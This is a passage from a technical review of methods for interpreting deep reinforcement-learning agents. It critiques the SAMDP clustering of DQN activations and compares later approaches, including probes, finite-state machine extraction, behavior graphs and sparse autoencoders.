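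This also complicates the diver claim in Seaquest, because the Technion group's saliency maps show which pixels affect the predicted value. A diver's pixels could raise the Q-values of all actions equally without changing what the submarine does. Explaining the choice of action requires measuring how each pixel affects Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′), such as the difference between firing and moving towards the diver.

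Researchers can make a similar separation for an ordinary DQN using the recorded Q-values. Subtracting a state's average Q-value from each of its Q-values leaves only the preferences between actions. With four actions, three of these numbers determine the fourth, so a researcher could plot them in three dimensions without t-SNE. Comparing that plot with the usual t-SNE map would show whether the clusters correspond to preferences.

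### How often the preferred action changes

Small gaps also make the preferred action unstable during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often one update changes the action with the highest Q-value. They used states from the replay memory to compare the current network with the older copy used for training targets, when that copy was exactly one update behind. On 15 Atari games, an average update to a Double DQN agent changed the preferred action in about 9% of states, although each update used only 32 recorded steps.

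It takes about one update to change DQN's preferred action in 10% of states, so during ten million updates the preferred action changes about a million times in an average state. The median guess among more than 50 researchers, including three of DQN's inventors, was that a 10% change would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

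At that rate, one more update to a Technion network would change the preferred action in about 6,000 of the 120,000 recorded states. The map would probably look much the same, because a single update changes the weights only slightly. Its clusters could persist through many updates while the preferred actions inside them kept changing. Nobody has published a comparison of the Technion networks before and after an update, but it would need only two successive copies of a network and one set of recorded frames.

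Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for the churn. Most changes occurred between actions that were not equivalent, so duplicate actions were not the main cause. Advantage learning, which widens the action gaps, reduced churn substantially. Holding the training data or the targets fixed made little difference, but churn fell sharply when they froze part of the network so that the rest learned as a linear function. They conclude that churn comes mainly from noisy updates to a deep network, in which every update can affect all states and actions.

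Many of these changes have little effect on the score. An agent can go up and then left, or left and then up, and reach the same place, so different actions within a cluster don't always mean the grouping is wrong. Counting disagreements would give a choice between equally good actions the same weight as one that loses a life. A useful measure therefore has to include how much worse the wrong action is.

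### What a grouping has to preserve

The theory of state abstraction describes which differences between states a model can safely omit. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise five kinds of grouping they defined in 2006. For each, they ask whether the best policy in the grouped model is also best in the original task, and whether an agent can learn the best policy from the groups by Q-learning, the method DQN is based on.

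| What states in a group share | Planning finds the best policy | Q-learning finds the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| rewards, and probabilities of moving to each group | yes | yes |
| Q-values of all actions under every policy | yes | yes |
| Q-values of all actions under the best policy | yes | yes |
| best action and its value | yes | yes, though the Q-values may not settle |
| best action only | not always | not always |

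Grouping states by their best action is enough to describe what an agent does, but planning with those groups can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the best action is "right" in both state X, worth 10, and state Y, worth 0. A model that merges them might give the group a value of 5. If an earlier state offers a choice between going to Y and taking a certain reward of 3, an agent planning with this model would go to Y, even though Y is worth 0. Walsh and colleagues found this problem in a small grid, where planning with only the horizontal position produced a worse policy even though the best action depended on nothing else.

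The Technion clusters satisfy none of the five conditions. States close together on the map can have different Q-values and dynamics, and including value in the clustering makes the values within a cluster more similar but not equal. A simple improvement, based on the fourth condition, would be to divide the states by preferred action before clustering them by value. Even then, the preferred actions and values would be the network's estimates, while the theory refers to those of the best possible policy.

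Exact equality is too much to ask of recorded Atari play, so approximate conditions are more relevant. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study groups in which the optimal Q-values of any two states differ by at most ε for every action. The theorem assumes a finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. If an agent follows the best policy from the grouped model, it loses at most this much value in any state:

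loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps:

1. The Q-values in the grouped model differ from the true ones by at most ε / (1 − γ).
2. The model may overrate one action and underrate another by that amount, so a single choice loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ).
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ again.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, these limits are 0.1, 0.2 and 20. No value can exceed 1 / (1 − γ), or 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing once ε reaches 0.005. An ε of 0.005 is an eighth of the average action gap that Wang and colleagues measured in Seaquest. The Q-values in a cluster of thousands of states are very unlikely to fall within such a narrow range.

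The bound describes the worst case, so a grouping that fails it may still work well. Abel and colleagues found in simulations that approximate groupings could reduce the number of states with limited loss. The recorded Q-values would show the range for each action in the DQN clusters, but the Technion papers report only averages. In its tests of fit, the group found good agreement between those averages and the SAMDP's values, but this does not show that the range is small.

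A more recent result separates the two ways in which a grouping can fail. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, consider a model that must use the same action probabilities throughout each group. They prove that its calculated values differ from the true optimal values by at most:

(2ε_V + δ) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_V is half the largest range of optimal values within any group. The term δ measures the loss from making the states in a group share one action instead of each using its own best action. Guan and colleagues point out that value estimates alone cannot reveal this loss.

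States 1 and 2 from the earlier example show why. Both have a value of 20.05, so ε_V is zero if they form a group. But their average Q-value is 20.00 for both left and right, so either shared action loses 0.05 on average. If δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the limit on the error is 5, about a quarter of the value of either state. Including state values in the clustering, as the Technion group did, reduces ε_V but does not necessarily reduce δ.

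The recorded Q-values would allow a direct estimate of this loss for each cluster:

L = average of max_a Q(s,a) − max_a [average of Q(s,a)]

Both averages are taken over the states in the cluster. L is zero if one action is best for all of them, and a disagreement between nearly tied actions adds very little to it. Calculating L with all 120,000 states in a single group provides a baseline. If L is 0.06 for that group and averages 0.05 over the clusters, the clusters explain little about the choice of action. If the average over the clusters is 0.005, they explain much more, at least by the network's own estimates.

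Guan and colleagues use Q-values in a similar way to decide when to split a group. In one set of navigation tests, success rates were below 60% when there were fewer than a fifth as many groups as original states. A Technion SAMDP has one cluster for every 6,000 recorded states. The comparison is only suggestive, because Atari recordings contain many near-duplicates and a SAMDP does not require a single action per cluster. Large values of L would make it wrong to describe a cluster as a situation in which the agent takes one particular action, but they would not make the SAMDP's transition counts wrong, because its skills leave the actions to the DQN.

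*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) offers theory closer to the SAMDP, identifying combinations of state groups and options that are guaranteed to allow near-optimal policies. The options are tied to the groups, much as a SAMDP skill is tied to a cluster. However, the guarantee requires a suitable set of options, and the skills identified by recording a DQN may not form one.

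### The claim of an internal model

Baram and colleagues at the Technion claim, based on their clusters and skills, that DQNs learn a model of the task in space and time without being trained to do so, and they identify this model with the SAMDP. Zahavy and colleagues repeat the claim in the merged paper. The claim could mean that an observer can predict what will happen from the network's activations, or, in a stronger sense, that the network itself predicts future states and uses those predictions to choose actions.

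The weak sense has reasonable support. If the activations mixed up states with very different futures, clusters based on them would be poor predictors of where play goes next. The eject experiment and the high values of the Breakout screens with the emulator bug also support the weak sense.

Q-values contain a limited form of prediction too. If the Q-values are accurate and the game is deterministic, the Bellman equation gives the value of the state that follows each action:

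V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r) / γ

If an action has a Q-value of 10.9 and brings an immediate reward of 1, the next state must be worth 9.9 / 0.99, or 10, where 0.99 is the discount factor. The network therefore has information about the consequences of actions that the agent does not take. But this information is one number per action, and many different screens could have a value of 10. The calculation also needs the immediate reward, which DQN does not predict separately.

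The SAMDP provides much weaker evidence for an internal model in the strong sense, because it summarises the agent and the game together. Its transition probabilities come from:

P(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The sum cannot be separated into the agent's choices and the game's response to each action. If the Breakout agent always moves left in a certain situation, the recording contains almost no information about what moving right would do, which a planner needs to know to compare the two actions.

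A clear SAMDP does not require an internal model. A program that played Pacman by working through a fixed list of joystick moves, without ever looking at the screen, would predict nothing. Clustering the frames from its games and counting the transitions might still produce compact clusters, long visits and predictable skills, because the structure would come from the maze and the list of moves.

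Baram and colleagues support their claim with the internal model principle from control theory. They interpret a 2003 theorem by Eduardo Sontag to mean that any system that solves a control task must contain a part that can predict the system's dynamics. The theorem covers only systems that adapt perfectly to a class of outside signals. Under certain technical conditions, such a system must contain a part that can generate those signals. For example, a cruise control that holds exactly the same speed on any steady slope needs a component that can supply a constant extra push, but it does not need a model of the road ahead. The Technion papers do not show that a DQN playing Atari meets the theorem's conditions.

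A more recent theorem comes closer to what the group wanted to claim. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They extract the model from the agent's behaviour by offering it a choice between goals that depend on how often an action leads to a certain outcome, then inferring the probability of that outcome from what the agent chooses. A standard DQN cannot be given such goals because it learns Q-values for a single reward, so the theorem neither establishes nor rules out that a DQN has a model.

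### Probes and edited activations

Linear probes are a more direct way to find out what information the activations contain. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a property of the game from the activations:

predicted property = v · h(s) + c

A researcher fits the probe's weights v and constant c to recorded examples of a property, such as the oxygen level in Seaquest, then tests the probe on whole episodes left out of the fitting. Unlike a t-SNE map, a probe uses all 512 activations and gives a measurable error. It needs the same controls as a map, because a probe of a network with random weights might also predict the oxygen level.

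An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. If the direction v is perpendicular to every difference between two actions' weights, changing the activations along it doesn't change the agent's preferences among actions. The last hidden layer has hundreds of independent directions like this. The information may just be carried over from the input, or it may affect only the network's estimate of the state's value.

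Editing the activations tests whether a property affects the choice. If a researcher adds k·v to the activations, the preference for action a over action a′ changes by:

k · (w_a − w_a′) · v

For the last hidden layer, we can calculate how a change in activations affects the Q-values without running the game. In the three-unit example, adding 3 to the first activation raises both Q-values by 3 and leaves the best action unchanged. Swapping the second and third activations reverses the best action but leaves the value unchanged. A probe could detect both changes equally well, but only the swap changes the agent's action.

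The same arithmetic could test the clusters. Let m_A and m_B be the average activations of clusters A and B. Adding m_B − m_A to the activations of a state in A moves it to the corresponding position in B. If the difference between the clusters matters for the policy, the highest-valued action should change to one common in B. If only the value changes, the clusters differ mainly in the reward the network predicts. These edits can produce combinations of activations that the network never generates, including negative ones, so researchers should also swap activations between real states.

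Probing and editing a network's representations can support a stronger claim. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained by reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They used linear probes to find representations of where the agent would later move and push boxes. When they edited those representations, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before moving.

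Taufeeque and colleagues examined the mechanism in the same kind of network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found groups of activations that represent directions of movement for each square, and filters that extend these into paths forwards and backwards. This is much closer to an internal model in the strong sense than a SAMDP is, because they traced how the network builds a plan and how the plan affects its moves.

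The Sokoban results make the Technion claim more plausible in one respect, since they show that training on reward alone can produce planning. But the Sokoban network has a memory and can compute for several rounds before each move, while DQN processes its four frames in a single pass and keeps nothing for the next decision. DQN therefore has much less chance to extend or revise a plan, although a single pass could still compute a short prediction.

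Breakout would be a good game for testing whether the network predicts where the ball will go. A researcher could train a probe to predict where the ball will next reach the height of the paddle, and compare it with probes trained on the raw pixels and on a network with random weights. The researcher could then edit an earlier layer to move the predicted landing point to the left without changing the probes' readings of the ball's current position and direction. If the agent then moved the paddle towards the new landing point, that would be good evidence that the network predicts the ball's path and uses the prediction to choose its action.

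## Later methods that group an agent's internal states

A SAMDP describes an agent from the outside and cannot play the game itself. Its clusters also come from a t-SNE map that changes from run to run. Later researchers have worked on both problems, first in video games and more recently with robots and chess programs.

### A map trained along with the agent

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) reply most directly to the DQN maps in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. They object that an Atari game shows the same scenes every time, so states may cluster because they look alike rather than because the network groups them by meaning. They also object that t-SNE layouts are unstable and that a person has to define the features and label the clusters.

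Their agents played four games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels as the agent plays. In Ninja, the agent jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom on the far right, and the ledges are in different places each time. The agents learned with PPO, which trains the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values.

Zhang and colleagues added two parts to the agent. The first is a small network, with layers of 128 and 2 units, that converts the agent's features into a point on a plane. The second is a "codebook" of eight points on the same plane, and each state gets the number of the nearest one. This works much like k-means with eight centres, except that the centres move while the agent is learning.

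The small network learns to preserve the similarities between states, which it measures as:

d(i,j) = (1 + ‖f_i − f_j‖² / α)^(−(α+1)/2)

Here f_i is the list of features for state i. Dividing by the sum over all pairs in a training batch gives p_ij, and the same calculation with positions on the plane gives q_ij. With α = 1, the formula is the Student-t curve that t-SNE uses on the plane. Zhang and colleagues set α to 20, which is close to a Gaussian, and use it in both spaces. Their map therefore lacks the stretching that widens the gaps on a t-SNE map. The loss is:

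L = −Σ p_ij · log q_ij

This equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimises plus the entropy of the p_ij. In t-SNE the activations are fixed, so the entropy is constant and doesn't affect the result. Here the features are still changing. If the loss can adjust them too, it also favours features that concentrate their similarity in few pairs, which means tight groups. Zhang and colleagues say that joint training makes the clusters denser both in the agent's features and on the plane, and they count this as an advantage. Denser clusters are easier to read, but they complicate their main question of whether agents group states without being pushed to.

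### The CoinRun comparison

To compare the new map with t-SNE, Zhang and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 states from CoinRun, a game similar to Ninja. The agent took a random action 20% of the time so that the states would be varied. They then halved the number of states and changed the random seed:

| Map | Clusters with all states | After halving the states | After changing the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
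| t-SNE, ordinary PPO agent | none clear | not compared | not compared |
| t-SNE, agent with the new module | many small ones | layout changes drastically | layout changes again |
| Learned map, agent with the new module | separate and complete | same layout, fewer points | same layout |

The learned map was almost certain to pass this test because the small network, once trained, always sends the same features to the same point, whatever other states are on the map. This is convenient because new states can be added directly to the map, which t-SNE does not allow. But the comparison does not show that the clusters themselves are stable. Testing that would require training several agents from different seeds and checking whether the same states are grouped together each time.

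The first row matters more for the DQN maps because the ordinary PPO agent is the closest match to the networks that DeepMind and the Technion studied. Its t-SNE map had no clear clusters; they appeared only in an agent trained with a loss that encourages them. Perhaps the Atari clusters came largely from repeated scenery, which Procgen removes. Or t-SNE may have hidden groups that were there, as Yang and colleagues showed it can.

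### Did the clusters have a meaning?

Zhang and colleagues described each cluster in words and paid 15 people to judge the result. Each person watched clips from two of three games, grouped by cluster, so every game had ten raters. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were:

- 4.10 to 4.30 for the statement that the clips in a cluster consistently show the same skill;
- 4.16 to 4.36 for the statement that they match the description;
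- 4.10 to 4.50 for the statement that the skills help in understanding the game and the agent's decisions.

People evidently found the clusters coherent, but there was no comparison group. Clips sorted by raw pixels, or by the agent's position on the screen, might also have scored 4. Participants also didn't have to predict what the agent would do next, which would be a harder test of understanding than agreeing with a statement.

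A comparison with untrained networks is more informative, and is close to the random-weight control that the Technion maps lack. With 50,000 states per game, Zhang and colleagues measured how often play moved to another cluster and how far the frames in a cluster were from their average image:

| Game | Chance of changing cluster per step, trained | Untrained | Pixel distance, trained | Untrained |
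|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.108 | 0.283 | 100.0 | 77.1 |
| Jumper | 0.222 | 0.583 | 110.3 | 104.6 |
| Ninja | 0.268 | 0.271 | 141.5 | 87.6 |

In FruitBot, the average visit to a cluster lasts about 9 steps with the trained network and 3.5 with the untrained one. In Ninja, the two averages are almost the same. Training also made the frames within a cluster less alike, slightly in Jumper and by more than half in Ninja. This is reasonable evidence that the trained clusters depend on more than overall appearance.

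The clusters may still depend on a small part of the screen. In Jumper, the agent looks for carrots using a radar in the corner that shows their direction and distance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the clusters depended on the radar, so they erased the carrot from a frame in the cluster for "touching the carrot below". The frame stayed in the same cluster. This fits their suspicion, but they tested only one frame and did not edit the radar. Two frames with the same radar reading can differ in almost every other pixel, so a large pixel distance does not rule out grouping by a simple visual cue.

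Unlike t-SNE, the method changes the agent being studied. The agent receives the cluster number as an extra input and chooses its action from both the state and the number. This input and the extra loss make it a different agent from the one ordinary training would have produced. Its scores stayed close to those of plain PPO, but two networks can score the same and represent the game differently. Someone who wants to understand an existing DQN cannot use the method as it stands, but they could freeze the DQN and train only the small network and the codebook on its activations. This would keep the stable map without changing the agent.

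One benefit of feeding the cluster number to the policy is that a researcher could give the agent the wrong number and see whether its action changes. This test is similar to editing the activations, but simpler.

t-SNE remains common for quick pictures. *CLAW* (2026) uses it to map what a model has learned about the changes between successive frames of Crafter, a survival game. The points are coloured by the player's actual actions, which the model never saw in training, and related actions form coherent regions.

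### State machines that can play

A cluster model that can take the network's place is much easier to test, because one can simply compare scores. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, built such models for Atari agents with recurrent networks. Unlike DQN, a recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. They converted it as follows:

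1. Record the memory and the features of each frame while the agent plays.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the features, that must squeeze their input through units with only three possible values: −1, 0 and 1.
3. Insert both into the network, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through these units.
4. If the score drops, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
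5. List every combination of values that occurs, and record which follows which.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite set of states that each have one action and a table giving the next state for each observation. A standard algorithm then merges states that are logically equivalent. With one choice of sizes for the autoencoders, the results were:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
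|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 |

The drop in Breakout occurs because the machine never presses fire, which the player must do to continue after clearing the first wall. The autoencoders had reproduced this rare moment badly. A SAMDP could lose the same moment without anyone noticing, because it is never used to play the game.

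Koul and colleagues also tried the method on small artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine, and it recovered that machine exactly in 11 of 12 set-ups. Nobody has tested a SAMDP this way on a task where the right clusters are known and the network has to learn them.

DQN has no memory to convert, but a similar test would work on its last hidden layer. One could replace each state's activations with the average for its cluster, pass that average to the output layer and let the agent play. With the Technion group's 20 clusters, the agent would have one preferred action per cluster and would probably play badly. Increasing the number of clusters until the score recovers would show how many are needed to capture the policy.

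### When a small machine misleads

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines hard to interpret. Merging preserves the agent's behaviour without regard to what the states mean, so one state of the Pong machine covered frames that a person would consider quite different. The researchers instead reduced the large, unmerged machines to their decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent sees. A run of 50 states with no branches, for instance, becomes a single arrow labelled 50.

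The large Pong machine had one decision point, at the start of each rally, with three possible sequences of moves. The frames that led to different sequences were almost identical, but the ball starts in a slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned to detect the difference.

To find out whether such choices mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score held up, the branch stayed out. In all seven Atari games they tried, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score:

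| Game | Decision points before | After | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 404 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 |

A machine with no decision points plays a fixed list of moves without looking at the screen, which is possible because the games were deterministic. This result shows that reading clusters as strategy is risky, since even a branch that does depend on the screen may not affect how well the agent plays. It also makes the earlier example of a Pacman program with a fixed list of moves more plausible.

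The Technion networks were not necessarily playing from memory. Before pruning, most of the machines in this study responded to the screen, although those for Boxing did not. The Technion agents also took 5% random actions during recording, so a fixed list of actions would soon have stopped matching the game. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, the method no longer produced simple machines, because different episodes passed through mostly different states. In Lunar Lander, a landing task with varied starts, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine.

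Newer work gives the user more control over the machine's size. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a second network to imitate the agent using a number of memory states that the user chooses. The rules of their planning problems are known, so a program called Storm can calculate the machine's expected score exactly instead of estimating it from sample games. In a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, the original network succeeded about 85% of the time, and a machine with three memory states succeeded 84% of the time.

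The machine has only three memory states, but it also takes the current observation as input, and this problem has about 158,000 observations. Its full table could therefore have about 474,000 entries, which is small enough to verify but too large for a person to read. Some policies are also hard to compress. In a harder problem, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants, the machine's performance fell further behind the network's as the network improved. A version of the imitating network without the memory limit kept up, so the limit caused the gap.

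### Grouping descriptions of the state

Other methods group the states the agent encounters, without using the network's activations. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Topin and Veloso introduced abstract policy graphs, which group states by which features matter to the policy. In 2022, McCalmon and colleagues introduced CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), which clusters states with a decision-tree method and labels the groups in words the user supplies. Both methods suit tasks whose states are short lists of named quantities. Atari frames would first have to be converted into something like the Technion group's hand-made features.

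In *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Du and Zhao (2024) built a model of this kind for self-driving cars. For cruise control, they reduced the car's speed, position and other readings to a few relations with the car in front, such as relative speed and distance. They divided each relation into the widest intervals that kept the error within a set limit, and did the same for actions such as braking. The intervals became the states and actions of an abstract MDP.

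They then examine the model with PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a probabilistic model, such as a system shutting down within four hours. The results are exact for the model, but they apply to the real agent only if the model is accurate. Suppose that in a SAMDP the agent loses a life on 5% of its visits to one cluster. Over 20 visits, the chance of at least one loss is about 64%. The Technion filter deletes transitions with a probability below 10%, so PRISM would calculate that chance as zero. Nie and colleagues simplify less drastically and consider it reasonable to keep 10% to 30% as many states as the original, which would mean at least 12,000 states for a Technion recording.

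Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) used a procedure closer to the SAMDP's in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*. They recorded 5,000 states from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, projected the 17 measurements of its posture and speed onto a plane with UMAP, and clustered the points. They chose ten clusters because that number gave the most predictable transitions. Nine of the clusters each led to one next cluster more than 70% of the time. The remaining one, cluster 5, in which the runner is in the air, led back to the start of the stride 276 times and into a longer recovery movement 244 times.

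They also examined the policy within each cluster, which the SAMDP leaves out. For every phase, they fitted a simple model that predicts the forces at the joints by adding up a separate contribution from each measurement. These models explained between 61% and 90% of the variation. In cluster 5, the speed at which the body was tilting mattered much more before the recovery movement than before a normal stride, a difference that a single model of the whole run could easily have missed.

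However, the phases are extremely short. In cluster 1, only 5 of 622 states were followed by another state in the same cluster, so nearly every visit lasted one step. A SAMDP would have discarded these visits as flicker. Yasui and colleagues also conclude that the policy has acquired the phases internally, but they clustered the runner's posture and did not examine the network's activations. Any controller that runs with a regular stride would produce a similar cycle of postures.

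*CausalXRL* (2026) fits causal graphs to the behaviour of agents in Pong and other tasks. It states that the graphs are meant to match what the agents do, not to recover their reasoning.

Several recent methods also drop k-means. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which the Technion group had suggested for SAMDPs, on a graph that combines how close states are with how often one follows another. *Divergent Paths* (2026) groups the steps of language-model agents with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself and leaves out unusual steps. The method is meant to predict whether an agent will succeed, so for a medical task it removes the last step, which contains the diagnosis. The eject experiment needed similar care, because a cluster of frames from the end of a life reveals how the game is going.

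### Behavior graphs

The closest current successor to the SAMDP is *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to help engineers see why a robot arm fails without watching hundreds of videos. The method takes the output of the part of the network that processes camera images and other observations, averages it over short windows of time, reduces it with UMAP and clusters it with k-means. It then merges successive windows in the same cluster into one segment and counts the moves between segments to get the probabilities on the graph. The averaging has much the same effect as the Technion group's time window.

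The main addition is that every recording ends in a node for success or failure. Each cluster then has a success rate:

success rate of c = successful recordings that visit c / all recordings that visit c

If many recordings pass through a cluster but few of them end in success, that cluster is a good place to look for the fault. Clicking on it plays the videos from the moment the robot enters the cluster. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, writes the captions.

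Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the graph assumes the next cluster depends only on the current one, which may be false. As an alternative, they offer a tree in which each node represents the whole path so far. In the earlier loop of A, B, A and C, the tree would separate the two visits to A, because only one follows B. Because the tree grows with every new order of events, they hide branches that fewer than 2% of recordings follow.

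They tested the graphs with 18 participants, who looked at 60 recordings of each task and chose which extra demonstrations the robot should learn from. The researchers had already retrained the robot on 30 demonstrations of each available kind, so they knew how good each choice was. Participants felt 40% less time pressure with the graph than with videos and found that it took 38% less effort, and 16 of the 18 picked the graph when given the choice.

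People did not make better decisions with the graph. Their average loss from choosing a less useful set of demonstrations was 0.9 percentage points higher with it, with a plausible range from 6.1 points lower to 8.5 points higher. In cooking, one of the three tasks, none of the options improved the robot significantly, so that task was a weak test of decision quality. The study supports the claim that graphs save effort, but it does not show whether they help people notice anything they would miss in videos.

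A second test measured how accurately the graph could be used to estimate a robot's progress through its task. Each cluster counts for a share of the total progress equal to the average share of time spent in it. If three successive clusters take 20%, 50% and 30% of a typical run, a robot halfway through the second is at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 45%. Over 43 data sets, with separate recordings for fitting and testing, the average error was 0.072, compared with 0.155 for an ordinary neural network using the same embeddings.

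Part of this advantage comes from defining the correct answer as a straight line from start to finish, which suits a method that draws straight lines within each stage. The method also requires the end time of the current stage, so it works only on finished recordings. Predicting success or failure is closer to the aim of the eject experiment. On that task the graph was no better than the ordinary network, scoring 0.802 against 0.804, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

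The most useful result for the DQN work is a comparison of inputs and projections. Bauer and colleagues checked how well the clusters matched stages of the task, which they marked by when the gripper opened and closed. The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts a stage as found only if the overlap is at least 75%:

| Input to the clustering | No projection | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own embeddings | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.160 |
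| Joint and gripper readings | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.182 |
| Features from a general image network | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.169 |

The policy's embeddings did best on average, which suggests that they contain something about the task that the robot's position and general image features do not. The Technion papers needed this kind of control. But with the policy's embeddings, clustering without projection beat clustering after UMAP. Bauer and colleagues kept UMAP anyway because its graphs were the easiest to read, a reason similar to the Technion group's for using t-SNE coordinates. The scores suggest that the most readable clusters may not be the most accurate, but they are inconclusive because they come from only three tasks and vary a lot between them.

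### Features instead of clusters

All the methods so far put each state in one group. But a Seaquest state can combine low oxygen, a diver on board and a nearby enemy, and a separate cluster for every combination would soon be unmanageable. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by describing each state with a few active features from a long list.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent in the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to put nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule decides which shape goes in which bucket, and the agent learns only whether each move was accepted. There were two possible rules, which assigned every shape to different buckets. The agent usually followed the sensible strategy of trying one rule and switching if the first move failed.

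The autoencoder turns the agent's activations h into a long list z of numbers that are zero or positive, then reconstructs h from z. It minimises:

‖ĥ − h‖² + β · Σ_j z_j + α · ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the list at zero. The third compares ℓ, the agent's scores for each possible action, with G(z), a prediction of those scores from the list, so the features have to preserve information about the agent's next action.

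Some features had a clear meaning. One was active at the start of an episode when the agent tried a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeded about half the time. Another was active on successful moves of a square to bucket 2. To measure this more generally, Tan and colleagues took all features that were at least 80% precise for a concept, meaning the concept was present at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. Together, these features covered every case for the choice of bucket and 79% of cases for the choice of shape.

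Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. When at least one of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. A group can be less precise than its individual features because their errors add up. If ten features are all active in the same 80 correct cases and each is also active in 20 different wrong ones, every feature is 80% precise, but the group is right in only 80 of 280 cases, or 29%. The third term of the loss also trains the features to predict actions, so we would expect them to reveal the chosen bucket. The researchers did not change any features to see whether the agent would act differently.

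Chess programs provide larger examples. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, for Maia-2, a network that imitates human players at different levels. Good reconstruction alone does not show that the features have anything to do with chess, so the researchers also looked for the feature that best matched each of 93 labelled concepts, and used one set of features to steer the network's play. With so many features, a few will match a rare concept by chance, so matches should be confirmed on new positions. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), earlier studies used sparse autoencoders to recover the positions of pieces, and to compare good and bad lines of play in Leela Chess Zero.

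The method would suit a DQN because its output layer is so simple. If the activations are approximately a sum of feature directions d_j, each multiplied by its strength z_j, then:

Q(s,a) ≈ Σ_j z_j · (w_a · d_j) + a constant for each action

Each feature therefore contributes separately to every Q-value. Suppose a feature has strength 2, and its product w_a · d_j is 0.30 for left and 0.25 for right. It adds 0.6 to the Q-value for left and 0.5 to the Q-value for right, so it mostly raises the value of the state and favors left by only 0.1. A cluster label can't be split into contributions like this. However, the formula is accurate only if the reconstruction is. When action gaps are as small as those in Seaquest, a reconstruction error of a few hundredths in a Q-value could reverse the agent's choice.

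### How the methods compare with the SAMDP

| Method | Input | Grouping rule | Model | Test of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMDP | t-SNE coordinates and value | k-means with a time window | clusters and skills | match with the network's values; eject experiment |
| Zhang and colleagues | features of an agent trained with the module | nearest of eight learned points | labelled map | ratings by 15 people; untrained network |
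| Koul and colleagues | memory and frame features | units with three values | Moore machine | score when the machine plays |
| Danesh and colleagues | the same, before merging | removal of needless branches | pruned machine | score after each removal |
| Hudák and colleagues | recorded observations and actions | fixed number of memory states | finite-state controller | exact expected score |
| Nie and colleagues | driving measurements | intervals | abstract MDP | abstraction error; PRISM |
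| Yasui and colleagues | posture and speed | hierarchical clustering after UMAP | graph of phases | fit of a simple model in each phase |
| Bauer and colleagues | policy embeddings | k-means after UMAP | graph ending in success or failure | decisions by 18 people; progress in new recordings |
| Tan and colleagues | activations at each decision | none; features can overlap | list of features | precision and coverage of known concepts |
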